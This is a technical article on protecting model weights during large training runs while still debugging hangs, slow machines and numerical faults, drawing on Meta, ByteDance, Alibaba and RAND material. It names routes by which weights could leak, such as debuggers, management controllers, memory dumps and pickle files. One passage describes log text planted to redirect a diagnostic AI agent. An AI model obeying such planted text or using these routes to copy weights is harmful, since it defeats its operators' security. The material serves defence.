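# Break-glass access and debugging in large AI training runs

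## Why long training runs need debugging and what a debugger can read

Training a large AI model is a single computation that runs for weeks or months on thousands of accelerators, which are graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips. It produces a set of learned numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies that train frontier models (the most capable ones of their day) therefore restrict who can log in to the machines that hold the weights. But these machines also break, often several times a day, and someone has to find out why. That person may need break-glass access, an emergency login that bypasses the normal access rules. Using it raises an alarm, and other people review it afterwards. The name comes from the fire alarm behind a pane of glass.

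Engineers can resolve most faults without break-glass access, and many without logging in at all. The evidence a fault leaves determines how much access they need. That access is more dangerous when the broken machine holds more of the model.

### The anatomy of a training job

A training cluster is made up of nodes, which are single servers that usually carry eight accelerators each. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 models, describes the layout of a large job. The largest model has 405 billion weights. At full size, its training job ran on 16,384 GPUs in 2,048 servers, and Meta divided the work in three ways at once.

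Tensor parallelism split each weight matrix into eight pieces, one for each GPU in a server. Pipeline parallelism divided the model's 126 layers among 16 stages, with one server per stage. Data parallelism repeated that 16-server arrangement 128 times and trained each copy on different text. The cluster therefore had 8 × 16 × 128 = 16,384 GPUs.

In each training step, the text runs forward through the stages, the error in the model's predictions runs back through them, and each GPU computes a gradient, the direction in which to adjust its own weights. The 128 copies then add up their gradients so that they all make the same change. Within each server, the eight GPUs also have to combine partial results in every layer. Engineers call each of these exchanges a collective operation. No GPU taking part in one can continue until all the others have contributed.

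For that reason, one stalled accelerator stops all the others. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) traces a stall through a job on 16 machines. Machine 15 gets stuck in a collective operation. Machine 14 then gets stuck sending data, and machines 12 and 13 get stuck waiting to receive data. The other twelve machines are healthy. They finish their share of the step and move on to adding up gradients, where they wait indefinitely for the four stuck machines.

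No machine in this chain has an error to report, since waiting for a partner is normal. A job that stops making progress without reporting an error has hung. At ByteDance, a hung job writes nothing to its logs until a timeout in the communication library expires after 30 or 60 minutes. The operators (or their software) then remove a suspect machine, put in a spare and restart the job from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training state. The job repeats whatever it computed after that checkpoint. Wan and colleagues say that for a large model on some 10,000 GPUs, the whole process from finding new machines to redoing the lost work often takes more than ten minutes.

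### Where the weights lie

The 405 billion weights of the big Llama 3 model take up 810 GB at two bytes each. A GPU in that cluster had 80 GB of memory, so no single chip could hold them. The model is split into 16 pipeline stages, so a node holds about a sixteenth of the weights, or 51 GB, and each of its eight GPUs holds a little over 6 GB. These figures are approximate because most stages have eight layers, while the first has seven plus the matrix that turns text into numbers, and the last has seven plus the matrix that turns numbers back into text. Meta's software keeps a stage's weights assembled between the forward and the backward pass, so the node holds the full 51 GB or so while it works through a step.

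A sixteenth of a model is of little use alone, so an engineer who can read only one node cannot copy the whole of Llama 3. This protection is limited because the cluster holds 128 copies of every stage, and any 16 of its 2,048 nodes contain the full model if they include one from each stage. It therefore matters a lot whether a login opens one named node or any node in the cluster. The share of the model on each node also depends on the layout. The later phase of the Llama 3 run, which trained the model to handle long texts, kept the 16 stages, so each node still held a sixteenth. If a model were small enough to train with two stages, each node would hold half of it.

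Unencrypted weights turn up in at least three places. One is the accelerator's memory, because the chip does its arithmetic on plain numbers. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft from the US standards institute NIST, lists caching model parameters among the ordinary uses of that memory. Another is host memory, the working memory of the server's main processor. Checkpoints commonly pass through it on their way to storage, and some operators deliberately keep them there to make restarts faster. ByteDance stores checkpoints in host memory and on local disks, and has each machine keep a backup for a partner elsewhere in the job, so a machine holds part of another machine's share as well as its own. The servers on which ByteDance tested this scheme have 2 TB of host memory, enough to hold all 810 GB of Llama 3 twice.

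The third place is the checkpoint store, which holds everything. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) calls a checkpoint both the recovery mechanism of a long run and "a portable copy of the model", and finds that existing security standards do not adequately cover how to protect it. Meta built its store to sustain 2 TB per second, enough to transfer 810 GB in less than half a second. An operator can encrypt checkpoints on disk, but every node that restarts from one must be able to decrypt and read its own part. If the node's credentials open the whole store and not just that part, the 51 GB limit no longer restricts what someone on that node can read.

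Speeding up recovery tends to give each node wider access. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system at Meta in which a GPU that comes back after a failure fetches its checkpoint directly from other GPUs, which saves minutes of waiting. Because nodes in this system answer requests for weights from other nodes during normal operation, a security team has to make sure that only the training software can make such requests.

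### Locked-down nodes and the ways past the lock

On a research supercomputer, the ancestor of the AI cluster, users log in and type commands at a prompt called a shell. Guo and Tomlinson list interactive shells among such a system's standard services. A locked-down node, by contrast, has no shell or debugger. It runs only approved programs and connects only to a few known addresses inside the secure zone, the part of the network where the company allows the weights to be. Engineers submit jobs from outside and look at the measurements that come back.

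The ban on debuggers is meant to protect the weights. A debugger reads and writes another program's memory, so someone who attaches one to a training process can make that process copy the weights out of the accelerators. An administrator can attach a debugger to any process, replace the program with another, or turn off the rule that forbids either, so anyone with administrator rights can read the weights.

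Even harmless evidence can require permission to read a process's memory. To find the cause of a hang, ByteDance collects stack traces, which list the functions each process is executing. It uses py-spy, an open-source tool that reads this list from the process's memory. The traces contain no weights, but the same permission would allow someone to copy them. At ByteDance, software takes the traces when a central controller signals it to, so individual engineers don't hold the permission, but the software that does also needs protecting.

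Someone can also get into a node without using its operating system, through the baseboard management controller. This is a small separate computer on every server's board that operators use to switch the machine on and off and update its firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that anyone who takes over this management layer could spread across a whole cluster, and recommends that operators give it their highest level of protection. If a company removes the shell from its nodes but leaves this layer open to a large support team, the risk remains in the management layer.

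Privileged access is the general term for a login or right that lets its holder read or change what runs on a node, including its memory. A person with standing access has it all the time, which is convenient when something fails at night but also means that anyone who steals their password can use it. With just-in-time access, nobody has the right by default. An engineer requests it for one purpose, usually gets it only after a colleague approves, and loses it when the time runs out. Break-glass access is for emergencies in which the approval route is down or too slow for the damage in progress. Just-in-time and break-glass access are easy to confuse because both tend to come up in a crisis, but just-in-time access is checked before the session, while break-glass access sets off an alarm and a reviewer asks afterwards what the engineer did and why.

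### Who the lock is for

The American research institute RAND (2024) sorted the possible thieves of model weights by their resources and defined five security levels by the strongest attacker that a system can probably stop. These attackers are amateurs at SL1, most professional opportunists at SL2, and criminal syndicates and insiders at SL3. An SL4 system can probably stop most standard operations by the leading state-backed groups. An SL5 system could probably stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states, but RAND considered that level out of reach at the time.

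The step from SL2 to SL3 is the important one for privileged access. SL2's threat model excludes insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level. SL3 includes them and requires more than one person to authorise sensitive actions involving the weights.

A dishonest employee is the plainest case. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, cites a former Google engineer convicted of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets, including hardware designs and training software, and people who used stolen identities to get remote IT jobs. These cases show that AI and technology companies sometimes hire dishonest people, but they are weak evidence of how often anyone tries to steal model weights. RAND adds that an employee need not be dishonest in any ordinary sense, since a recruiter can use a false identity and appeal to the employee's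 convictions, or disguise a bribe as payment for trying out a new product. Vetting is the usual safeguard, and the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out five tiers of it.

To the computer, a thief using an employee's credentials looks the same as the employee. One of RAND's examples is the breach of LastPass, a company that stores passwords, which began with a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer. A patch for the flaw had been available for more than two years. RAND groups this kind of attacker with insiders because most of the measures that limit an insider also limit someone impersonating an employee. When fewer people have access, there are fewer accounts worth stealing, and when access is temporary, a stolen account lacks it for most of the day.

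Malicious software, by contrast, may not need a login. Training jobs depend on many layers of outside code, and RAND cites a December 2022 attack on a package that PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, depended on. Code that enters a job this way runs next to the weights with the job's own permissions. Rules about who may log in don't stop it, so the approved-program list and the restricted network are there for this case.

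Some of RAND's experts held that no company can secure its weights without drastically cutting the number of people with access, for instance to the low tens. Others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or not worth the drawbacks, a large part of which is that debugging becomes harder. RAND's benchmark for SL5 puts security so far above availability that nobody may connect an outside device to the isolated network, even to debug a critical production issue. Whether a company could operate under such a rule depends on how often it has critical issues and how many of them require a person to intervene.

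### How often jobs fail

If a job depends on *N* parts that fail independently, and each lasts *T* hours on average, the first failure comes after about *T*/*N* hours. *MCCL* (2026), a paper on communication between GPUs, repeats an estimate that counts only network links. Even if each link lasted five years on average, a job on 100,000 GPUs would probably have its first failure within half an hour. Dividing five years (43,800 hours) by 100,000 gives 26 minutes.

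The Llama 3 run is still the usual reference for real numbers, though it is now dated. Over 54 days, Meta counted 466 interruptions. It had planned 47 of them, for work such as firmware upgrades. The other 419 were unplanned, roughly one every three hours. (Wan and colleagues quote a hardware failure every 2.78 hours for this run, but that is the figure you get by dividing the 54 days by all 466 interruptions, including the planned ones.) Meta attributed about 78% of the unplanned interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems. The most common causes were faulty GPUs (148), GPU memory (72), software bugs (54), network switches and cables (35) and unplanned maintenance (32). Meta's table gives the 148 as 30.1% of the total, which must be a mistake, because the counts add up to 419 only if 148 is correct, and 148 is 35% of 419.

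People had to intervene significantly three times in those 54 days, and software handled the rest. This is the most encouraging published number for anyone who wants to lock the nodes, but it comes from one run at one company, and the paper does not define "significant".

Salpekar and colleagues give newer figures from Meta for a recurring job on about 32,000 GPUs, which was interrupted 2.3 times a day per 1,000 servers. The equivalent rate for Llama 3's unplanned interruptions is 3.8, assuming all 2,048 servers ran throughout, so individual servers seem to have become more reliable. But the newer job is twice as large and still stops about nine times a day. Hardware again accounts for 78% of interruptions, but defects in the GPUs' computing circuits fell from the most common cause to the fourth after Meta worked to reduce them. GPU memory is now the most common, with 155 of 678 interruptions.

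The same paper puts the interval between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. Restarting every machine takes up to ten minutes, which leaves eight for training, or 44% of the time. Meta instead lets the healthy copies of the model keep training while the broken one recovers, which raises the share to 80%. The 18-minute figure is uncertain, because Salpekar and colleagues call it an estimate in one place and production data in another, and the failure rate from the 32,000-GPU job implies a failure about every 50 minutes at this scale. Either larger jobs fail more often per server or the two figures measure different things.

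In three months, ByteDance's platform ran 778,135 training jobs of all sizes and recorded about 55,000 incidents. Errors from CUDA, the software layer through which programs use NVIDIA's GPUs, made up 36.1% of the incidents, hangs 9.9%, slowdowns 0.8% and numerical faults 0.3%. Another 17.3% were deliberate restarts by engineers to change code or data. Two large production jobs on 9,600 GPUs give a better idea of frontier training. One had 175 incidents in three months, about two a day, and the other had 125 in one month, about four a day. ByteDance still kept up to 97% of the elapsed time productive.

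It managed this largely by restoring jobs without first diagnosing the failures. In 19 large jobs, removing a machine that the monitoring had flagged resolved 32.52% of failures, retrying resolved 22.70%, and reverting to older code resolved 9.20%. Only 1.23% needed the elaborate procedure that ByteDance reserves for faults it cannot otherwise locate. An operator with enough spare servers can remove a few healthy ones along with the faulty one, and so does not have to inspect any of them while the job is stopped.

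The remaining cases are few but slow to diagnose. Wan and colleagues report a hang that took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose by hand, which on a 9,600-GPU job would come to over 14,000 GPU-hours. Silent data corruption, in which faulty hardware produces a wrong result without raising an error, can take longer. One case at ByteDance took more than eight hours of stress tests. At Meta, 37 of the 678 interruptions were numerical faults or silent corruption. Engineers traced them to seven servers, and the investigations lasted several hours to several days. *LLM-PRISM* (2026), a study of how faulty GPUs disturb training, cites Google's estimate of one such event every week or two during Gemini training.

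### What each kind of failure leaves behind

An engineer who has to explain a failure starts from its symptom, which helps determine what evidence to collect first but does not establish the cause. In one month of ByteDance's jobs on more than 2,000 GPUs, infrastructure caused 21 of 26 hangs, and users' own code caused the other five. By contrast, user code caused 41 of 62 illegal memory accesses, a kind of crash.

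Engineers diagnose hangs and slow nodes mostly from timing data. *Mycroft* (2025), a paper on tracing faults in collective operations, distinguishes jobs that halt without an obvious alert from jobs that run slowly. *MCCL* cites an average of 72 minutes for slowdowns caused by network congestion, and longer for those caused by failing hardware. In both cases the engineer needs to know which accelerator joined which collective operation and when. Salpekar and colleagues collect this information in less than 1 MB per GPU, none of it weights, whereas each GPU in the Llama 3 example holds 6 GB of weights.

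Outright hardware faults are often easy to detect. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026), an analysis of training on 504 GPUs, concentrates on faults that NVIDIA's driver records in the system log as error numbers called XID codes. These include GPUs that drop out, memory errors and broken links between GPUs. A software crash usually leaves an exit code and an error message. It may also leave a memory dump, a file of the program's memory contents that can carry weights out of the secure zone if nobody stops it.

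Numerical faults are harder to debug. *Scalable Pretraining of Large Mixture of Experts Language Models on Aurora* (2026), a report from a supercomputer project, distinguishes hard node failures, after which the run exits, from soft ones, after which the run continues with a node that produces NaN ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation). Unless someone catches it, the NaN spreads into the weights and then into the checkpoints. The project's software therefore checks the loss (the measure of the model's error) and the gradients on every accelerator, which reveals nothing about the model worth stealing. These checks would not have been enough in one of Meta's cases, where engineers traced the corruption to 32 consecutive weights, out of two trillion, that had suddenly jumped above ten million. They then identified the server that had held those weights and tested it. Finding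 the 32 required reading the weights, or at least running a program that did.

| Failure | How it shows | Evidence it calls for | Does the evidence contain weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hang | Progress stops and no error appears | Record of which accelerators joined which collective operation; stack traces | No, though a memory dump of the hung process would |
| Slow node | Steps take longer | Timing of collective operations for each accelerator; temperatures, clock speeds, network counters | No |
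| Numerical fault | The loss jumps or becomes NaN, or a later evaluation of the model goes wrong | At first the loss, gradient sizes and NaN checks for each accelerator; then comparison of checkpoints or inspection of single weights | Not at first; in the hard cases yes |
| Hardware fault | The driver reports an error, or a node disappears | XID codes, counts of memory errors, results of the manufacturer's tests | No |
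| Software crash | The program exits with an error | Exit code, error message, stack trace; sometimes a memory dump | Only the memory dump |

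## Diagnosing hangs and slow machines without logging in

When a job hangs, an engineer has to find the machine that stopped first among hundreds or thousands that are all waiting. The training software already has most of the information needed, because it numbers the collective operations on every accelerator. The engineer can usually find where the problem began by comparing those numbers across the job, without logging in to a node.

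### One hang from start to finish

In a hypothetical job on four GPUs, one process drives each GPU. Engineers call these processes ranks and number them from zero. Each rank runs on the server's CPU and queues work for its GPU, including collective operations, which go through NVIDIA's communication library, NCCL. All ranks must queue the same collective operations in the same order, but NCCL does not check that they do.

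At 02:00, rank 2 tries to read its next batch of training text from a storage server that has stopped responding. Ranks 0, 1 and 3 have their text, so they finish their calculations and enter operation 4,182, an all-reduce, which adds up the gradients of all four ranks. Rank 2 never queues the operation, so the other three wait. PyTorch runs a watchdog, a separate thread that checks how long each operation has been running. At 02:10, after the default limit of ten minutes, the watchdog on rank 0 stops the process with an error that mentions NCCL, although the timer is part of PyTorch.

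The timeout message comes from the rank whose timer ran out first, which is rarely the rank at fault, according to PyTorch's *Flight Recorder*, a post based on Meta's experience. The message also omits the line of code that started the operation. Without better records, engineers often have to rerun the job with extra debugging settings, and finding the cause can take hours or longer.

The post describes a tool, also called Flight Recorder, that keeps better records. On each rank it stores the latest collective operations (2,000 by default) in a buffer in host memory and overwrites the oldest. Each entry has a sequence number, the type of operation, the size and number format of the data exchanged, and the chain of function calls that led to it. It also has a state, which shows whether the CPU has scheduled the operation and whether the GPU has started or completed it. When one rank times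 out, PyTorch alerts the others over a separate network connection, and every rank writes its buffer to a file. Meta gets a complete set of files from nearly every timeout. An analysis program then lines up the entries by sequence number. For the invented job, the result would look like this:

| Rank | Last operation completed | State of operation 4,182 | What the CPU is doing |
|---|---|---|---|
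| 0 | 4,181 | Started | Waiting for the GPU |
| 1 | 4,181 | Started | Waiting for the GPU |
| 2 | 4,181 | No entry | Reading training data |
| 3 | 4,181 | Started | Waiting for the GPU |

Rank 2 is the only rank with no entry for operation 4,182, so the hang began there. The last column comes from stack traces, which Flight Recorder does not collect at the time of the hang. An engineer needs these traces to tell a stuck data reader from a hung GPU. In this case, they direct the engineer to the storage server rather than the GPU.

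Other faults produce other patterns. If rank 2 had entered a different type of operation from the rest, its program would probably have taken a different branch, perhaps because of a condition that depended on its data. Different data sizes would suggest that someone passed the wrong arguments. If all four ranks had started the operation and none had completed it, the network would be the likely cause. In one case at Meta, every rank seemed to be stuck in the same kind of operation, but the call records showed that some ranks were in one operation and others were in the next. Wrong input sizes had let some ranks finish the first one early.

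Across four training systems at Meta, three of them for recommendation models, more than 60% of timeouts began on the CPU side, due to slow data loading, slow checkpointing or diverging code. Network and hardware faults caused 20 to 30%. In almost all cases the ranks were out of sync, so a longer time limit would not have helped.

Flight Recorder's files contain no weights. The sample entry in PyTorch's tutorial *Flight Recorder for Debugging Stuck Jobs* consists of sizes, number formats, times, states, file names and line numbers. Sizes and function names can reveal something about a model's design, which a company may also want to protect, but nobody can reconstruct the weights from them. On a locked-down cluster, the operator should use PyTorch's option to send the files to other storage, because by default PyTorch writes them to the node's own disk, where nobody can fetch them without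 logging in. The files are in Python's pickle format, which can run code when someone opens it. An attacker who controls a node could use this against the engineer who reads its file, so it is safer to convert the files to plain text in an isolated program first.

### Checking a job while it runs

A job on 10,000 GPUs loses almost 1,700 GPU-hours in ten minutes of waiting. An operator can shorten the wait by comparing the records while the job is running. A second PyTorch tutorial demonstrates this on two ranks, one of which sleeps before its fifth collective operation. A small server on each rank exports the records and stack traces every three seconds. The records reveal the missing rank well before the 15-second timeout, and its stack trace shows the line on which it is sleeping.

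NCCL has its own status service, described in NVIDIA's *RAS* (reliability, availability and serviceability). A thread in each process regularly exchanges messages with its counterparts in other processes, over ordinary network connections that should not compete with the training traffic. A client program can query any process for a summary of the whole job. In one of NVIDIA's examples, 26 ranks have launched operation 6,650 and six have only reached 6,649. This gap is normal if the numbers rise when the query is repeated, since some ranks always arrive a little later, but if the numbers stay the same, the job may be stuck. In another example, NVIDIA deliberately stopped one of 32 processes. The summary took about two seconds and identified the missing rank, its node and its GPU. If the service cannot reach a process for 60 seconds, it lists the process as dead.

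Slow machines are harder to find, because the whole job slows down at once. Flight Recorder can help by timing each collective operation, though this uses some extra CPU time. Fast ranks enter the operation early and wait inside it for the slow rank, which enters last. The slow machine therefore records the shortest duration, and the healthy machines can look like the slow ones.

### Grouping stack traces

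Wan and colleagues describe how ByteDance's system, ByteRobust, locates hung machines from stack traces alone. The central controller requests traces from every machine if network traffic between machines stays at zero for ten minutes, or if the GPUs' computing units are mostly idle.

ByteRobust first picks out the processes that matter on each machine. These include the main training processes and the helpers that load data and save checkpoints, since a helper can cause a hang while the main process looks normal. It then groups the stack traces by comparing their text. In a healthy job most machines run the same functions, so the system treats the largest groups as healthy and the rest as outliers. Last, it looks for a set of machines that the outliers all belong to, such as those running one copy of the model's pipeline.

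In ByteDance's example of a stall on 16 machines, the traces of machines 12 to 15, which form one pipeline, differ from those of the other twelve. ByteRobust removes all four without identifying machine 15 as the origin, because taking the time to do so would be more wasteful than removing three healthy machines.

Diagnosing a slow job requires repeated samples, because a healthy machine may look abnormal in a single set of traces. ByteRobust takes five sets, ten seconds apart, and in each one flags the group of machines with the most outliers. It then removes the group flagged most often.

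### Removing machines before the cause is known

Stack traces are one step in a sequence that starts with lightweight checks. ByteRobust checks for kernel faults every two seconds, GPU faults every ten and network faults every thirty. If a GPU vanishes, it immediately stops the job and replaces the machine. Network faults often clear up without help, so it waits for repeated alerts, such as two within five minutes. When a job crashes with no obvious cause, it tests the GPUs and then the connections within and between machines. If every test passes, it restarts the job on the same machines, and if that fails, it reverts recent code changes. As a last resort, it runs replay tests on small groups of machines.

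Replacements come from a pool of spare machines that have already passed checks and sit in a low-power state. ByteDance uses past failure rates to estimate how many machines are likely to fail at the same time, and keeps enough spares for 99% of cases, or four spares for a job on 1,024 machines. In simulated failures, this restarted jobs up to 10.87 times as fast as resubmitting the whole job. But the calculation assumes that machines fail independently and one at a time, and when the system removes a group of machines because of their stack traces, the group can be larger than the pool. In one 9,600-GPU job, each pipeline had eight machines, of which usually only one or two were faulty. To replace a whole pipeline with only four spares, the system would have to find the other four machines through the slower normal route.

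Most machines in each group that ByteRobust removes after a hang are therefore healthy. Eight machines have 64 GPUs, or 0.7% of the GPUs in that job, and the healthy machines can return after testing.

In the two large production jobs, this method resolved 24 of the 49 hangs and slowdowns without human intervention, and reverting code resolved the other 25. Wan and colleagues also compare ByteRobust's recovery times with those of targeted stress tests. For CUDA errors, for example, ByteRobust averaged 93 seconds and the tests 518. The comparison does not include hangs or slowdowns, so the paper offers better evidence that ByteRobust handles many of them automatically than of how fast it does so. When a hang shows up only as missing traffic, the ten minutes of silence add to the time the analysis takes.

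The 25 reverted changes also make it harder to say what usually causes hangs. In ByteDance's separate one-month count, infrastructure caused most hangs. Meta found mostly CPU-side causes, but it counts a slow storage server as CPU-side, while ByteDance would probably count it as infrastructure. Meta's figures also come largely from recommendation models, while ByteDance's cover only large language-model jobs. The mix of causes matters because replacing a broken machine fixes the hang, but a job with a bug in its code will hang again on the replacement. An operator that often changes its training code needs the call records as well as spare machines.

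Removing a machine from the job early makes the weights much easier to protect, because the operator can then wipe its memory and disks before letting engineers examine it freely. In one of ByteDance's cases, ByteRobust removed six machines and restarted the job after a hang during an evaluation of the model. Several days of background stress tests then found that two of the six had defective computing cores. But a restart also destroys the state of the hung processes, so the system must save the stack traces and operation records first.

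### Diagnosis from machine measurements

An operator may be able to find a faulty machine without stack traces. *Minder* (2024) describes a detector that uses only the monitoring data machines already produce. A faulty machine often shows an unusual pattern in this data for some time before the whole job stops, and Minder looks for that pattern. It ran for more than a year on jobs of up to thousands of machines, which had two faults a day on average. It reacted within 3.6 seconds on average, with a precision of 0.904 and an F1-score (which combines precision with the share of faults found) of 0.893. These figures imply that it found about 88% of the faults and that roughly one in ten of the machines it flagged was healthy. That is accurate enough to replace flagged machines automatically if some spares are available, but Minder does not explain what was wrong with them.

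For slow jobs, *EROICA* (2026) and *FLARE* (2026) also examine the training program itself. *EROICA* profiles functions on all machines during normal operation and compares their behaviour to find the ones that differ. It has run for 1.5 years on clusters with about 100,000 GPUs and reports 97.5% success on difficult performance problems. *FLARE* runs a small tracing program alongside each job and has been used on 6,000 GPUs for more than eight months, mainly for cases where training became slower than before. Both collect more data than Minder does, which a company that trains its own models can allow but a customer who rents the machines may not.

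### When the operator may not see the code

A cloud provider has to repair jobs whose code and data belong to someone else. *Evolution of Aegis* (Dong, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes how Alibaba Cloud does this. An AI company faces a similar problem if it wants its support staff to keep a training run going without seeing the model.

Existing diagnostic tools did not suit Alibaba. ByteDance's earlier system, MegaScale, times important sections of the training code, which requires changing that code. Customers refuse such changes and often treat the details of their models as highly confidential. Microsoft's SuperBench tests machines with standard workloads and needs no customer code, but a full run takes hours and cannot detect a fault that occurs only during training. Alibaba's own network tools were designed for failures involving one sender and one receiver, but in a training job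 most machines report the same timeout together.

The first version of Aegis combined the job's output log with logs from servers, network cards and switches. When these did not identify a specific device, Alibaba had to take every machine in the job out of service and test it. For the second version, Alibaba modified the collective communication library. Customers did not have to change anything, because the library is a separate plug-in in the common training frameworks. The library sits between calculation and communication, so it can record whether a machine ever reached an operation. This distinguishes a machine that stopped calculating from one that could not send its data. The share of failures that Aegis could diagnose in place rose from 77% to nearly 100%.

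The first version of Aegis cut the GPU time lost to diagnosis by 71%, and the second cut the remainder by 91%, which gives the overall reduction of more than 97% that Dong and colleagues report. For confidentiality, they took these figures from Alibaba's own language-model project, which grew more than 40-fold over the 16 months. The method does not require seeing the code, but the published evidence comes from jobs whose code Alibaba could have read. Aegis also checks machines before customers receive them, because more than 73% of tasks (presumably of those that failed) failed during initialisation. These checks reduced restarts by 84%.

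Customers still have to trust a modified library, because it runs inside their process and handles the gradients and, in some training layouts, the weights. The provider has chosen to record only diagnostic data, but the library could record much more. A careful customer would want to review its code and check which version is running.

*Mycroft* traces the same layer in more detail, recording how the pieces of data within a single collective operation depend on each other. Sequence numbers are enough when one rank is missing from an operation, but when every rank has joined and the data has stopped moving, an engineer needs this finer record to see where it stopped. ByteDance has used Mycroft in production since October 2024.

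### Diagnostic commands in place of a shell

All these systems collect evidence that somebody thought of in advance. An engineer with an unfamiliar hang will want other evidence, and on an ordinary server would open a shell to get it. A locked-down cluster can instead offer a list of diagnostic commands. The engineer sends the name of a command to a proxy, a server between the engineers and the nodes. The proxy checks the engineer's identity and the request, runs the command with its own credentials, records what it did and returns the output. Another engineer reviews each command's code before it joins the list, and this review can happen without the time pressure of judging each line of a live shell session during an emergency.

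The arguments should be fixed or chosen from a short list. NVIDIA's status client, for example, accepts a host name and port number, so an engineer who could set these freely could direct it at machines unrelated to the fault. The service also accepts plain text over the network. The same port takes the STATUS command, which only reads the job's state, and, since NCCL 2.31, CONTROL commands, which change the running job. A proxy that forwarded whatever the engineer typed would allow both, so a safe proxy accepts a request for the status and writes its own message to NCCL.

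Limiting output slows a leak. Suppose someone could use a faulty command to read memory. With a limit of 10 KB per reply, copying the 51 GB of weights on a Llama 3 node would take about five million requests, or 59 days at one request per second. With a limit of 10 MB, it would take about 5,100 requests, or 85 minutes at the same rate. The proxy therefore needs to limit the total output each person can receive as well as the size of each reply.

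The command should also return no memory contents. A stack trace should show function names and line numbers but not the values of variables, which may include parts of the model. The list should exclude any command that produces a memory dump.

Reviewers also have to check for side effects, even in tests that seem harmless. ByteDance once traced a slowdown to NVIDIA's own diagnostic tool, which had removed a limit that operators had set on the GPUs' clock frequency. The GPUs ran at the wrong speed after the test ended.

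NCCL's newer diagnostics work well through a proxy. One command compares driver versions, settings, memory errors and the state of the links between GPUs across the job, and reports recent XID error codes. Some of the checks need elevated rights on the node, but the proxy can run them and return the results without giving the engineer those rights. The proxy then holds elevated rights on every node, which an attacker would gain by taking it over, so it needs at least as much protection as the nodes.

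### AI agents as diagnosticians

An AI agent could use the same list of commands. The published evidence from 2025 and 2026 is thin, and most of it concerns language models that read records after the event. Wan and colleagues mention an earlier system, by Hu and colleagues, in which a language model reads a stopped job's logs with the help of hand-written rules. They object that it uses no information from the running job. This is a serious limitation for hangs, because a hung job writes no logs until the timeout. *KAIOps*, a platform at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, detects faults with a trained model, then uses a language model and a database of known relationships to suggest causes and repairs. Its evaluation on data from Kuaishou's training clusters found competitive performance. This kind of test can measure how well the system interprets evidence, but not what an agent would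 do with commands on a live job.

The closest match to a reviewed command is NVIDIA's *fr-analysis*, a set of instructions and a script for AI agents. The agent runs the script on a folder of Flight Recorder files, and the script groups the operations and isolates the ranks responsible for a hang. The agent needs to read only that folder and doesn't need access to the nodes. Because the script does the comparison, the language model only has to start it and interpret the result. *fr-analysis* is a tool rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show how often an agent would reach the right diagnosis.

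Without such measurements, there is little reason to give a diagnostic agent more access than a person would get. Logs are a particular risk because any program in the job can write to them, so malicious code could leave text that the agent mistakes for an instruction. An agent with a shell might then act on it with full privileges. If the agent can only run reviewed commands, the worst outcome is probably a wrong diagnosis or the needless removal of a machine. An agent can also send requests far faster than a person, so the limit on total output matters more.

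### The hangs that remain

When a network fault stops an operation that all ranks have started, their records may be identical, so no rank stands out as the cause. Meta's engineers then look for repeated failures that involve the same cables, switches or GPUs, which requires a history of many jobs. They also need this history to tell a broken GPU from a bug in a calculation, because both can leave the same record in a single job, but the broken GPU goes on to disrupt unrelated jobs.

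Occasionally the ranks queue their operations in the same order but the GPUs execute them in different orders. This can happen when a GPU belongs to several groups that communicate separately. NCCL has had a setting to prevent it since version 2.26. *Initial commit of flight recorder trace (#130764)*, the first version of PyTorch's analysis program, warns that sequence numbers may not be enough to match some operations across ranks without records from the start of the run. After a long run, a buffer of 2,000 entries no longer holds those records.

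Stack-trace grouping assumes that the largest group of machines is healthy, so it fails when a bug stops most machines in the same place. ByteRobust would then remove the few machines that look different, which may be the healthy ones, and the job would hang again. ByteRobust might eventually recover the job by reverting the code, but the engineers would still have to find the bug, and for that they need a way to reproduce the hang.

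## Finding numerical faults from statistics and replay

A training job with a numerical fault usually keeps finishing steps and saving checkpoints, but some of the numbers in them are wrong. These numbers include the weights, which the company has locked away, so the engineer can't simply look through them to find the error. In most cases, software inside the secure zone can examine them instead and give the engineer a few kilobytes of results.

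### How training produces wrong numbers

The easiest fault to notice is a loss spike, a sudden jump in the model's error. An unusual batch of text, a bug, or a broken chip can cause one. Some spikes fade within a few steps.

Overflow is more destructive. Every number format has a largest value, which is 65,504 for the two-byte format float16. A larger result becomes infinity, and subtracting infinity from infinity gives NaN. Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one overflow can quickly spread through the whole model. The developers of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion weights, had repeated loss explosions in float16. *Training with Confidence* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports that they reduced the problem by limiting the size of the gradients and switching to bfloat16, which also takes two bytes but reaches about 3 × 10³⁸ because it keeps fewer digits.

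Software errors can shift the results without such an explosion. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes Amazon's tests of five openly released models on three training frameworks. The tests found 61 problems, 32 of them silent. At least 16 of the silent problems were in runs that passed the checks for stable training. In one case, the software excluded the end-of-reply token from the loss, so the model never learned to stop. In another, 92% of the sampled weights that a step should have changed kept their old values, because the updates were too small for bfloat16 to record.

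Silent data corruption comes from the hardware. Server memory usually has an error-correcting code that repairs one flipped bit and detects two, but this code does not check arithmetic, as *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) points out. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026) simulated faults in a GPU's circuits for more than three million simulator hours. The faults produced NaNs, infinities, zeros and flipped bits, and single-bit flips were a minority. The damage depends heavily on which bit flips. In bfloat16, flipping the lowest bit of 0.5 gives about 0.504, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

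### Why the evidence is sensitive

A training job stores its numbers in arrays called tensors, which hold weights, gradients and activations (the intermediate results that one layer passes to the next). Any of the three can reveal the model.

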